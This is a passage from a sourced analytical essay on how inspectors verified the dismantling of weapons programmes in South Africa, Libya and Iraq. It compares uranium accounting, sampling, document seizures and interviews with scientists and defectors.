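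Staff were most useful in explaining the losses. The process mixed uranium gas with hydrogen, and a chemical reaction in the plant consumed some of the uranium. In the records, uranium lost this way looks the same as uranium that someone has removed. The operators had learned from experience how the plant behaved, and its scientists had spent years trying to stop the reaction. The specialist said that without their help "we would've had no chance", according to PNNL. The inspectors needed this tacit knowledge to interpret the physical record, but they still checked the staff's explanations against the logs and the uranium.

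Barletta and Ellington report that in September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the plant could have produced matched South Africa's declaration. The IAEA had not accounted for every kilogram of uranium-235, but the reconstruction showed that the discrepancy could be explained without a hidden stock of bomb material.

The General Conference's resolution is more cautious than the "positive verdict" Stumpf describes. In it, the IAEA's members take note of the inspectors' report and ask South Africa to remain transparent. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the agency, writes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that inspectors were still checking past production of low-enriched uranium. In its annual statement for 2010, the agency concluded for the first time that all of South Africa's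 nuclear material was in peaceful use.

Heinonen also writes that the 1993 figures matched once inspectors had counted "prior unreported" uranium from the weapons. Perricos and Kelley instead recall that South Africa had included the bomb uranium in its first inventory and had kept quiet only about where it came from. Their version fits better with Heinonen's own statement that the possible output agreed with that inventory.

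### What the inspectors were told in 1992

The 1992 investigation also shows how little interviews can reveal when officials want to keep a secret. After receiving a tip, the inspectors asked to see Vastrap. They found a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor, and their hosts said the air force used it as a storeroom and workshop. Stumpf later wrote that a corrugated iron shed stood over one of the two test shafts, and this was evidently the same building. The inspectors took environmental samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test. South Africa had never tested a bomb there, but the samples could not reveal what the shaft was for.

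At Pelindaba, the inspectors visited Building 5000, which the Atomic Energy Corporation described as an abandoned facility for reactor research. According to Barletta and Ellington, scientists had used it in the late 1970s to test the uranium assembly for a bomb. The inspectors could not tell from the empty building that the corporation's description was incomplete.

The IAEA reported in September 1992 that it had no evidence of undeclared facilities or nuclear material. De Klerk announced the bomb programme six months later. The agency had been asked to check whether the uranium inventory was complete, and it was, but that check had not revealed the bombs.

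Perricos claimed in the PNNL discussion that the agency would soon have had to raise the subject itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. The 1992 report contains no such warning, and Perricos was speaking years later. If he was right, the quantity of uranium revealed the programme while the people who knew about it were still saying nothing.

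### Verifying bombs that no longer existed

De Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built six bombs and destroyed them, and he invited the IAEA to see everything. Teams of about twelve made three main visits, in April, June and August. Kelley calls these "transparency visits" because South Africa had built and dismantled the bombs before it joined the NPT, so it had no legal duty to account for them. Many of the inspectors came straight from Iraq and expected the South Africans to lie, but Kelley recalls that both sides relaxed within a day or two.

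South Africa said it had destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and software, according to *South Africa* (2023), an archive's description of a 1993 document. On the day of de Klerk's speech, officials destroyed the last papers on how the government had made its decisions. But Perricos recalled that staff had kept important parts from each bomb, such as electronics, and records listing the numbered parts that had gone into it. He and a colleague spent about four days in a vault matching the parts to the records. South Africa and the IAEA then trucked the records into the desert and burned them so that nobody could use them to build the bombs again.

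Inspectors could tell from the surviving parts that a particular bomb had existed and that staff had taken it apart. They also wanted to know which sites had taken part, what each had done, how far work on more advanced bombs had gone, and what the engineers had planned to do next. The parts could not show this, and the drawings and policy papers were gone, so the inspectors had to ask the people who had done the work. They could test some of the answers, for example by visiting a site or by checking that the uranium described for each bomb fitted the total. They could not check the government's intentions this way, which may be why accounts still differ on when the programme became military.

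Interviewing bomb designers risked teaching inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons how to make one. Kelley writes that he was the only IAEA employee with the necessary clearance, and that he conducted every interview in which South Africans revealed design details. A cleared Russian contractor helped in June. Perricos, who was Greek, remembered a less strict arrangement. The bomb records were in Afrikaans, so the agency's director general let him examine them with a Norwegian colleague who knew Dutch. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the records in the vault contained less about the designs than Perricos suggested.

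South Africa also barred inspectors from asking about its foreign suppliers, because the suppliers had broken sanctions and might face prosecution, and about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. Stumpf gives the invitation to inspectors as "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", while Perricos leaves out "within reason". The ban on asking about suppliers mattered more for future proliferation than for the uranium count, because a supplier who had helped South Africa could help another country without the inspectors knowing who he was.

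Much of what the inspectors learned has since disappeared. The IAEA kept the detailed records in a single place and did not share them with member states. Kelley writes that by 2004 the agency could find almost none of them. Someone found a few in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them a year later. Kelley wrote his history partly from memory to fill the gap, so much of that account depends on one person's testimony.

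### A thousand people who kept quiet

About 1,000 people worked on the weapons programme over its lifetime, and about 400 at its height, according to Barletta and Ellington. Stumpf puts the cost at under 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. He concluded that a reasonably advanced industrial country could master the technology. But the United States had trained South Africa's nuclear scientists under a civilian agreement, and in 1976 the programme's founder, A. J. Roux, credited much of its progress to that training (Pabian, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, 1995).

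The government kept the programme officially secret from its approval in 1974 until 1993. Foreign governments knew well before then that something was going on. According to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, Dieter Gerhardt, who spied for the Soviet Union in South Africa, recalled that Soviet officials approached the Americans about it in 1976. The satellite images of Vastrap followed in 1977. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa that may have been a nuclear test. South Africa denied involvement, and experts still dispute the cause. Renfrew Christie, who spied on the programme for the African National Congress, spent more than seven years in prison. Pabian, who had followed South Africa for the US government for over twenty years, writes that the remaining question was how far the programme had gone.

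The South African case counts against the idea that insiders will report a secret weapons programme. Hundreds of people could have told the inspectors about the bombs in 1992, yet the IAEA wrote that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. Many staff knew only their own part of the work. Karel Fouche, a scientist from the programme, said in 2003 that people who feel besieged can be surprisingly quiet (Los Angeles Times, *S. Africa Provides Cautionary Tale*). Staff also had less to report than an informant in a country that was breaking a treaty, because South Africa built the bombs before joining the NPT.

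Secrecy laws still bound former staff ten years after de Klerk's speech. Leslie Gumbi, the foreign ministry's director for disarmament, told the Los Angeles Times that even his own government could learn only so much from them. The outgoing white government had destroyed many of the documents because it did not trust its successor.

After 1993 the IAEA continued to track machines that Armscor had distributed from the Circle factory to other plants, visiting those plants to confirm that the machines were used only for peaceful work. Perricos described no similar arrangement for the engineers. A law of August 1993 made it a crime for South Africans to help anyone develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but a government can enforce such a law only if it learns of the offence. South Africa later prosecuted a Swiss and a German resident over their alleged part in an illicit nuclear supply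 network, according to *Statement by A S. Minty, Governor for South Africa*.

Kelley thought some of the most useful skills remained at Somchem, the ammunition plant near Cape Town where the bomb work had begun. By 1993 the plant had no known part in the weapons programme, and inspectors found little of the old work there. But it had the test equipment, computer codes and experienced staff to start a new programme quickly. The agency still closed the case once it had accounted for the uranium and the bombs. If it had considered rare skills the main danger, it would have had good reason to keep watching Somchem's staff.

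### Project Coast

South Africa also had a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, which ran during the 1980s and into the 1990s. Its scientists worked with anthrax, cholera and botulinum toxin, as well as drugs such as ecstasy. The Los Angeles Times reports that the government dismantled the programme without formal inspections. Some details, including attempts to poison people with anthrax in cigarettes and botulinum toxin in milk, came out later at the hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid era.

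The hearings were a kind of verification through testimony, and they revealed facts that inspectors could not have found by weighing material, such as whom the programme was intended to kill. They could not establish whether anyone had kept a culture or a recipe, because officials had destroyed much of the documentation and there was no biological equivalent of the uranium inventory.

Gumbi said in 2003 that the government did not know where all of Project Coast's former staff were, and worried that they might sell what they knew. Officials were more concerned about individual specialists in biology than in nuclear weapons, which does not fit the common explanation that nuclear experts were scarce and biologists plentiful. A likely reason is that South Africa could lock up its bomb uranium, leaving a former bomb engineer without the main ingredient, whereas a microbiologist who took a sample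 home might need little else.

The lack of a treaty body explains more. South Africa had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but the convention had no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, did not take effect until 1997. The UN secretary-general could send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, but had no mandate to confirm that a state had dismantled a programme. The IAEA, by contrast, already had staff in South Africa when de Klerk gave his speech.

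The government's willingness mattered as well as legal authority. The IAEA had no legal authority over the dismantled bombs and could inspect them because the government wanted it to. The government had much less reason to want inspectors at Project Coast. De Klerk could reveal the bombs without admitting that South Africa had broken the NPT, and doing so helped to end the country's isolation. Revealing the biological work would have meant admitting a breach of a treaty in force and attempts to murder the government's opponents. An international inspectorate with a right to enter might have overcome that reluctance, but we cannot tell from the South African case, because the two programmes also differed in what they left behind to measure.

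## Libya: verifying a programme bought from a foreign network

Like South Africa, Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme voluntarily. But it had bought nearly all its equipment abroad and, by its own account, had never enriched any uranium, so the inspectors had no production history to reconstruct. They had to establish what Libya had ordered, how much of it had arrived, and whether anyone in the country could make it work.

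In March 2003 the head of Libyan intelligence approached British intelligence and offered to renounce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Hart and Kile, in *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* (2005). British and American intelligence officers visited Libya in October and December and interviewed scientists, who reportedly spoke openly. That October, an American-led operation intercepted a freighter, the BBC China, carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli. Libya announced its decision on 19 December. Ten days later it gave the IAEA a four-page "time line" of more than 20 years of undeclared nuclear work.

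The agency's director general described the investigation to its board in several reports, all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. Two came out in May and August 2004 (IAEA, 2004), and the report of September 2008 (IAEA, 2008) closed the case. The board had already found in March 2004 that Libya was in breach of its safeguards agreement, but its resolution also commended Libya for putting things right. ElBaradei (2004), the director general, forwarded the resolution to the UN Security Council "for information purposes only".

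### What Libya bought and what it got working

Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, from Niger. Before it could enrich this uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges, it had to convert it into uranium hexafluoride. In 1984 it ordered a conversion plant from a Japanese company. The plant arrived in modules with no instructions for assembling or operating it, and the equipment for making hexafluoride never arrived. Libyan engineers tested the plant without uranium in 2002 but never ran it. From the early 1980s until 1992 a foreign expert helped Libyan technicians try to develop a centrifuge, but they never got one working.

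The other source of centrifuges was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had led his country's enrichment work and sold the technology through a network of middlemen. He first offered it to Libya in January 1984. A Libyan official later told the IAEA that Libya had declined because it lacked the people for such a programme. Libya had reached a deal with Khan by 1991, but a UN embargo in 1992 left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai.

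Libya went back to the network in 1995 and bought on a much larger scale. It received 20 complete centrifuges of an early type and parts for 200 more, then two centrifuges of an advanced type, and it ordered another 10,000 of the advanced type. It also received a machine workshop, about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, and documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Libyan engineers got single centrifuges of the early type to run and began linking them into groups, but had not completed any group by April 2002, when they moved the equipment for security reasons. Parts for the advanced machines, but not the rotating components, started arriving in quantity that December, and inspectors found them still in their boxes a year later.

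Libya was also short of uranium in a usable form. Its two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contained about 1,350 kg of uranium. Less than 10 kg of that was uranium-235, which makes up 0.711 per cent of natural uranium, so even perfect centrifuges could not have extracted half of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

Libya's purchases included training in subjects such as welding, quality control and computerised machining. But Libya said that nobody gave its engineers practical training in assembling or running centrifuges. They did have written instructions for assembly and testing, in manuals on compact disc.

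American intelligence analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya owned, but they treated buying parts as proof of being able to use them. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a nuclear weapon by 2015. Two years later, after learning of new purchases, they brought the date forward to 2007, assuming that Libya would get foreign help. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission on intelligence, notes that the inspections showed the 2007 date to be unrealistic. The analysts' earlier scepticism, based partly on Libya's lack of trained scientists and advanced industry, was more accurate.

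Lack of skill only partly explains Libya's failure. The advanced centrifuges lacked essential parts, the embargo held up earlier deliveries, and Libya abandoned the programme only a year after the large shipments began. The work of the 1980s is better evidence that skill mattered, because Libyan technicians then had roughly a decade to work and an expert to help them.

### Checking Libya's account

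The yellowcake was the easiest part to verify, although Libyan workers needed several months to rearrange the drums so that inspectors could reach them. The inspectors counted 6,367 drums, which matched both Libya's declaration and the producers' documents. They tested 160 randomly chosen drums for natural uranium, and weighed and sampled another 23. If 1 per cent of the drums had held something else, testing 160 would have had about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

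Most of the sensitive equipment went to the United States between January and March 2004, some of it under IAEA seal. This stopped Libya from using it, but the agency still needed a full inventory to check what Libya had declared. A container of centrifuge parts reached Libya as late as March 2004, because the authorities who seized the BBC China had overlooked it. Libya itself reported the container. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) describes the nuclear weapons programme as completely eliminated by mid-March 2004. That is fair for the centrifuges, but Libya was still looking for a buyer for its yellowcake in 2007, according to Arms Control Today's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain*.

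Environmental samples supported Libya's statement that it had never put uranium through the conversion plant. Inspectors also found particles of highly enriched uranium on the centrifuge equipment, which Libya said had come with the equipment. The authorities in the country that had supplied most of the older parts took their own samples and shared the results, but the agency wanted to do its own tests. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the agency some centrifuge components, and the analysis supported Libya's explanation.

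Libya had few papers on its dealings in the 1980s and early 1990s, and said the rest had been lost in repeated reorganisations. Shipping and payment records helped to fill the gaps for later purchases. But some of the surviving papers were false. In 2002 Libya bought uranium compounds for laboratory use in bottles whose labels mostly named other substances. When Libya named the supplier to the IAEA in 2005, officials in the country where the company claimed to be based said the labels were forged.

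Libyan officials answered most questions clearly, but their timeline of dealings with Khan's network wrongly began in 1995. Libya described the 1984 meeting and the 1991 deal only after members of the network disclosed earlier contacts to the IAEA in early 2007. Iranian scientists, whose country had also bought from Khan, had seen some of the stored equipment in Dubai, which gave the agency another way to check Libya's account. The omission may have been innocent, since the programme's head had held the post only since 1995, but interviews in Libya alone had not corrected it.

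Witnesses abroad also helped the IAEA investigate two boxes of microfiche containing designs for other nuclear facilities, including a plutonium extraction plant. The agency traced some of the engineers who had drawn up the designs in 1986. They said their employer had told them that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but had not named the client. The numbering of the boxes suggested that others were missing. Libya said it had received no more, and the agency could not determine whether this was true.

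The IAEA graded its confidence in Libya's statements. It called a statement "consistent" if it matched all the information the agency had, and "not inconsistent" if the agency had too little information to confirm it but nothing credible against it.

| Question | Main evidence | IAEA's finding in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| How much yellowcake did Libya have? | Drum count, samples, producers' documents | Consistent |
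| Where did the enriched particles come from? | Samples from Libya and from Pakistani components | Consistent |
| What did Libya buy in the 1991 deal? | Network members, shipping papers, Iranian scientists | Not inconsistent |
| Did it buy more hexafluoride? | Interviews in Libya and with the network | Not inconsistent |
| Did it work on a weapon design? | Site visits, interviews, a review of Libyan industry | Not inconsistent |
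| Where did the hexafluoride originate? | Chemical impurities, transport route | Unresolved |

*Case Study* records that analysts at the US Department of Energy attributed the hexafluoride to North Korea in 2005. Three years later the IAEA still could not confirm the material's origin. It had compared the impurities with historical databases and found no match.

Libya's lack of skill counted as evidence only on the question of weapon design. Libya said it had not assessed whether the design documents were useful. The IAEA called this "surprising" in May 2004, given how much the country was spending on enrichment. Inspectors visited universities, military workshops and missile plants, and concluded that Libya could not design or make the components of a weapon, which made its statement easier to believe. But they could not establish that Libya had handed over every copy of the documents. Members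 of the network had more weapon information than Libya had shown the agency, much of it in electronic form.

### Witnesses in other countries

In South Africa the inspectors could rely on the plant's own records and staff, but could not ask about foreign suppliers. In Libya the suppliers were the main subject of the investigation. The network had arranged for entities in thirteen countries to make or ship equipment for the advanced centrifuges, so the IAEA needed help from governments that had no duty to open their companies' files. Legal proceedings slowed some of the IAEA's talks with the middlemen.

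Foreign witnesses were harder for the Libyan government to coach than Libyan staff, but they had their own interests. A middleman facing prosecution might understate what he had sold, or name other people to help his case. Their testimony was most useful when it included a checkable detail that Libya had not mentioned, such as a meeting before 1995.

Intelligence services penetrated the network before inspectors reached it. According to *Case Study*, this revealed centrifuge shipments bound for Libya by 2000, and later the sale of a weapon design. Libya could not order 10,000 centrifuges without telling people abroad, whereas South Africa could run its enrichment plant for years without foreign suppliers knowing what it produced.

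### The scientists afterwards

Britain ran programmes to move Libyan weapons scientists into peaceful work, and in 2007 it signed a broader agreement on scientific cooperation. The United States offered less. Arms Control Today reported that by August 2007 the US nuclear security agency had sent experts on eight visits to give training and seminars, but that talks about a nuclear medicine centre had produced no agreement. Libya complained of broken promises, and a British diplomat admitted that Britain's own efforts had "not been a straightforward process".

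These programmes were separate from the verification, and the IAEA's findings did not depend on where the scientists went. Libya had also relied on foreigners, whom no Libyan scheme covered. According to *Case Study*, the CIA reported in early 2003 that several hundred Iraqi chemical and biological weapons experts had been in Libya over the previous decade. That claim may be unreliable, since the CIA was badly wrong about Iraq's own weapons at the time.

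### The mustard gas Libya did not declare

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004. It declared 24.7 tonnes of sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, along with 1,390 tonnes of ingredients for chemical weapons, 3,563 empty bombs and three former production plants, according to IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*. By February 2011 it had destroyed 54 per cent of the declared mustard (OPCW 2012). The destruction plant then broke down, and the uprising that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi began.

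That November the new government reported chemical weapons that Gaddafi had hidden at two other sites. OPCW inspectors had just confirmed that the declared stock was intact, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. The inspectors verified the hidden weapons in January 2012, when everything was at the declared depot.

Accounts differ on whether the hidden shells were loaded. An OPCW spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile* said they were not, but OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) lists 1.6 tonnes of mustard in projectiles, bombs and bomb cartridges. Libya's declared total had risen by exactly that amount, from 24.7 to 26.3 tonnes, so the spokesman was probably wrong. The original declaration had omitted about 6 per cent of the mustard. Libya destroyed the last filled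 munitions in January 2014, according to OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014).

OPCW inspectors had visited Libya regularly since 2004, but only at declared sites, and IDSA points out that no challenge inspection had ever been carried out in any country. IDSA recommends more modern equipment, but this would not have helped at places the inspectors never entered. The United States and Britain had the closest contacts with Libya, but they had little reason to accuse it of cheating, because they had negotiated the disarmament deal and Washington was presenting it as a model for other countries.

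American intelligence estimates were too rough to reveal that Libya had hidden some of its mustard agent. Analysts had thought that Libya might have made 100 tonnes, four times what it declared, but they had expected only about 1,000 bombs, and it declared more than 3,500. Both errors were far larger than the amount of mustard Libya hid. *The Rollback of Libya’s Chemical Weapons Program* (Tucker, 2009) drew lessons from the case for other countries before the hidden weapons came to light.

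Interviews had not revealed the shells either. A small number of guards and officers can look after a few hundred munitions, and inspectors who do not know that a store exists cannot know whom to ask about it. Arms Control Today cited a newspaper report that American officials suspected Iran of supplying the shells. If it did, the foreign witnesses were Iranian officials, who had much less reason to talk than a middleman under arrest.

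The discovery is also a reason to place less confidence in the nuclear findings that depended more on Libya's word, such as its denial of any work on weapon design. In 2008 the IAEA based its conclusion partly on Libya's "cooperation and transparent response", while the same government was hiding mustard gas from another inspectorate. The uranium count and the Pakistani samples are as reliable as before.

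The American and British teams had almost no evidence about biological weapons except what Libyan officials and staff told them. According to *Case Study*, one official said that the country had planned an offensive programme and dropped it before 1993. A more senior official would not discuss the programme's purpose, and some junior staff denied that there had been even a defensive one. Every suspect site the teams visited had a legitimate civilian use.

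## Iraq: the same inspectors facing three kinds of weapon

Unlike Libya and South Africa, which let inspectors in by choice, Iraq had to accept them after it lost the Gulf War, and it went on hiding nuclear, chemical and biological work from them for years. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare and give up all three kinds of weapon, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA set up an Action Team for the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. The inspectors left in December 1998. UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), went back with the IAEA in November 2002 and stayed until just before the American-led invasion in March 2003.

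Iraq is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the three fields, because the inspectors faced one government and had much the same powers in each. The match is not perfect. Thorne (1992) pointed out in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the IAEA's inspectors had already worked together for years, whereas UNSCOM had to build its teams from nothing. The IAEA also knew the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where it had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear material twice a year.

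### Defectors, magnets and payrolls

The first nuclear team, of 35 people, arrived in May 1991. One group quickly located most of the reactor fuel that the IAEA already had under safeguards, including some that Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. The other group looked at the rest of Tuwaitha, nearly three-quarters of which the agency had never inspected. It found buildings stripped of equipment, some of them wrecked further after the air raids. Accounting for the declared material had worked, but it had revealed nothing about activity in nearby buildings, a failure that later led to the Additional Protocol.

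According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, an Iraqi engineer who defected to the Americans disclosed that Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with very large magnets. American analysts had ruled this out because the United States had given up the method as slow and inefficient after the 1940s. The inspectors had already noticed that a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, had an electricity supply far too big for one. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme now studied the inspectors' photographs of the site.

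Reconnaissance photographs also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team left. In June a second team tracked the discs, which were calutron magnets, to a military camp. While guards held the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a collection of extracts from the agency's reports. On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

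Inspectors at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya confirmed the engineer's account of both sites, but experts at American laboratories doubted his claims about how well the calutrons worked, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reposted by acamedia.info. Other leads were wrong. Early in 1992, an IAEA team searched a site for a reported underground reactor and found no underground structure, according to a United Nations document.

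In September 1991, again acting on intelligence, the sixth nuclear team entered two buildings in central Baghdad that housed the weapon design project. Iraqi officials took back most of the documents the team found, kept them for about six hours and, by Iraq's later account, removed the reports on weapon design. The inspectors then refused to hand over another set of documents, and the Iraqis held the team in a car park from 24 to 28 September. One of the documents the inspectors kept was a progress report on developing a bomb. Organisation charts and payrolls showed that the programme was large, well organised and well funded.

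In a *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, Iraq complained to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. Such files let inspectors work out who did what without relying on staff to tell them. But inspectors established the purpose of the work from the technical report, and in October Iraq admitted that it had studied weapon design.

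By February 1994 the IAEA had removed from Iraq all the weapon-usable nuclear material it knew of. It told the Security Council in 1998 that Iraq still had a "cadre of well-educated, highly experienced personnel" from the programme. Iraq's apparent decision to keep its technical teams together made outsiders suspicious, according to ISIS's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. From 1997 Iraq's declarations listed the key managers at certain sites, and inspectors interviewed staff at work. The agency moved most of its resources from investigating Iraq's past work to monitoring, without waiting for the specialists to disperse.

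### Chemical weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, so UNSCOM already knew that the weapons existed. It had to find out which kinds Iraq had made, how many, and what had happened to them. Its experts compared Iraq's purchases and production with the weapons it had used, surrendered or destroyed.

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons itself, in breach of Resolution 687. It told UNSCOM only in March 1992 and claimed to have no records of the destruction. It also lied about the amounts, saying that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles when the true figure was 83, according to UNSCOM's October 1995 report, contained in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The extra six made Iraq's missile accounts add up while concealing that it had built missile engines of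 its own.

UNSCOM's chairman reported in June 1995 that the bulk of the chemical and missile work was complete. In August the inspectors obtained Iraqi documents that showed how much they had missed. Iraq had said that its work on VX, a nerve agent, lasted from April 1987 to September 1988 and never went beyond the laboratory. According to the documents, the work ran from May 1985 to December 1990, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale. Iraq then admitted producing 65 tonnes of an ingredient used only for VX, enough for about 90 tonnes of the agent. Muthanna, the main chemical weapons establishment, had also made at least $100 million of undeclared purchases.

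Inspectors had been talking to Iraqi officials throughout. According to the chronology CBW Events, a chemical team interviewed senior officials in April 1994 to verify earlier information. Iraq's declaration the following March still concealed the scale of its VX work. According to vLex, Iraq had refused in late 1993 to let another chemical team interview soldiers stationed near the site of an alleged attack.

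### Growth media and the biological programme

The inspectors had no known stockpile of biological weapons to count. Iraq maintained that ten people had done basic military research at one site and written ten papers. Counting cultures would not have shown how much Iraq had made, because cultures regrow. But Iraq had imported tonnes of growth media, the nutrients on which bacteria grow.

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for the growth media and equipment, according to FAS. It published the result in April 1995 in a report from the United Nations (1995). One Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg of media in 1988. Iraq said that this was for diagnosing patients in hospitals, which by its own figures used less than 200 kg a year:

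**39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years' supply**

The manufacturer guaranteed the media for four to five years, so hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kg before they expired. Iraq had also bought the media in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although hospitals normally use packets of a kilogram or less because opened media spoil quickly. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it in 1991, along with the paperwork. It produced documents to support this and later admitted it had "recreated" them.

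Other evidence supported the same conclusion. A potential supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. At Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed plant, the original design included expensive safety features that such a plant would not need, and no foreign contractor had ever visited. Iraq had also lied on an import certificate about where it would install one of the plant's vessels.

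The growth media provided evidence similar to that of the electricity records in South Africa. UNSCOM could use them to show that the civilian explanation was impossible, but not to work out how many weapons Iraq had made or to find any. The method depended on Iraq having bought a bulky input abroad, from suppliers whose governments were willing to help. It would have been much weaker against a country that made its own media or bought a little at a time.

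On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted for the first time that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, though it denied putting them into weapons. The admission is often attributed to a defection that happened five weeks later. The growth media were only part of the reason for it. In May Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, had offered to deal with the biological question if the UN would declare the nuclear, chemical and missile cases settled, and Iraq hoped that such a declaration would lead to an end to sanctions.

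### Hussein Kamel and the documents in the chicken house

On 7 August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad for Jordan. He had been in charge of Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the biological declaration it had submitted that month and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It declared making at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax. It blamed Kamel for hiding all this from his colleagues as well as the UN.

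On 20 August an Iraqi general suggested that UNSCOM's chairman stop at Kamel's farm on his way to the airfield. The chairman's team found boxes in a locked chicken house there. They contained more than half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme, along with microfiches, videotapes and some missile parts. UNSCOM thought Iraq had withheld other papers, such as production records and the defence ministry's archives.

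Iraq made its most important disclosures before the UN had interviewed Kamel, apparently because the government expected him to talk. The chairman met him only afterwards, on the way home through Jordan. Kamel's departure achieved more than his answers could have. We can also learn little from his case about scarce experts, because he was an official with authority over all the programmes and knew more about decisions and hiding places than about laboratory technique.

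UNSCOM never resolved the biological case. In January 1999 it could not present a material balance for biological weapons because there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance" (United Nations, 1999). It compensated by monitoring widely. By October 1995 its list had 79 biological sites, including 35 universities or research centres and 13 breweries, distilleries or dairies. Only five of the 79 were known to have played a significant role in the weapons programme. States were then starting talks on verifying the biological convention, and the list gave them an idea of how many ordinary workplaces inspectors might want to enter.

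### Lists and interviews under Resolution 1441

In November 2002, the Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers over people, which have no equivalent in the nuclear safeguards agreements. Resolution 1441, as reprinted in the University of Texas' *The Politics of Oil*, entitled them to the names of everyone who worked or had ever worked on Iraq's weapons programmes. The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* also allowed them to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and to help the person's family leave the country.

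Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA in 1991 and now headed UNMOVIC, asked Iraq for the names of its weapons scientists on 12 December 2002. Later that month Iraq handed over a list of more than 500, UN News' *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons* (2002) reported. Iraq eventually supplied 31 lists of scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Five of the lists named people who had handled or destroyed banned weapons material.

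The interviews went less well. By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had interviewed none of the 16 people it had asked to see in private, because they insisted on having a witness, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2003). Three agreed in early February, just before Blix was due to report to the Security Council. Reuters reported that others then insisted on tape recorders, which UNMOVIC would not accept. A recording would have let an interviewee prove to his own government that he had said nothing disloyal, but it would also have let the government check what he had said. In all, UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested.

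The IAEA conducted its own interviews. In January one man refused to speak privately and talked with an Iraqi official in the room. UN News' *UN inspectors continue efforts to interview Iraqi scientists* (2003) reports that on 12 February the agency privately interviewed a scientist from the old centrifuge programme, while a senior biological scientist came to his appointment with UNMOVIC but declined to be interviewed on its terms. One private interview with a senior scientist lasted about four hours, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*. No private interviews took place outside Iraq.

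American and UN officials thought that interviews, combined with CIA information, could prove that Iraq had not fully disarmed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Inspections Set to Enter New Phase*. The Bush administration pressed UNMOVIC to encourage scientists to defect, and some officials wanted to remove them from Iraq by force if necessary. Blix replied, "We are not going to abduct anybody," according to Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*.

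Blix did want to talk to Iraqis, but for a narrower purpose. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that where authentic documents were missing, interviews "may be another way of obtaining evidence", according to UNMOVIC's text of the speech. He was especially interested in people who had destroyed weapons in 1991 and might be able to say what they had destroyed and where, so that his teams could dig there. The British Iraq Inquiry later recounted that he also doubted any interview inside Iraq could be free of pressure, even though the government by then seemed to be encouraging people to come without minders. Taking a scientist abroad with his wife and children would have removed some of the pressure, but not if he had brothers or parents at home.

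### Denials that turned out to be true

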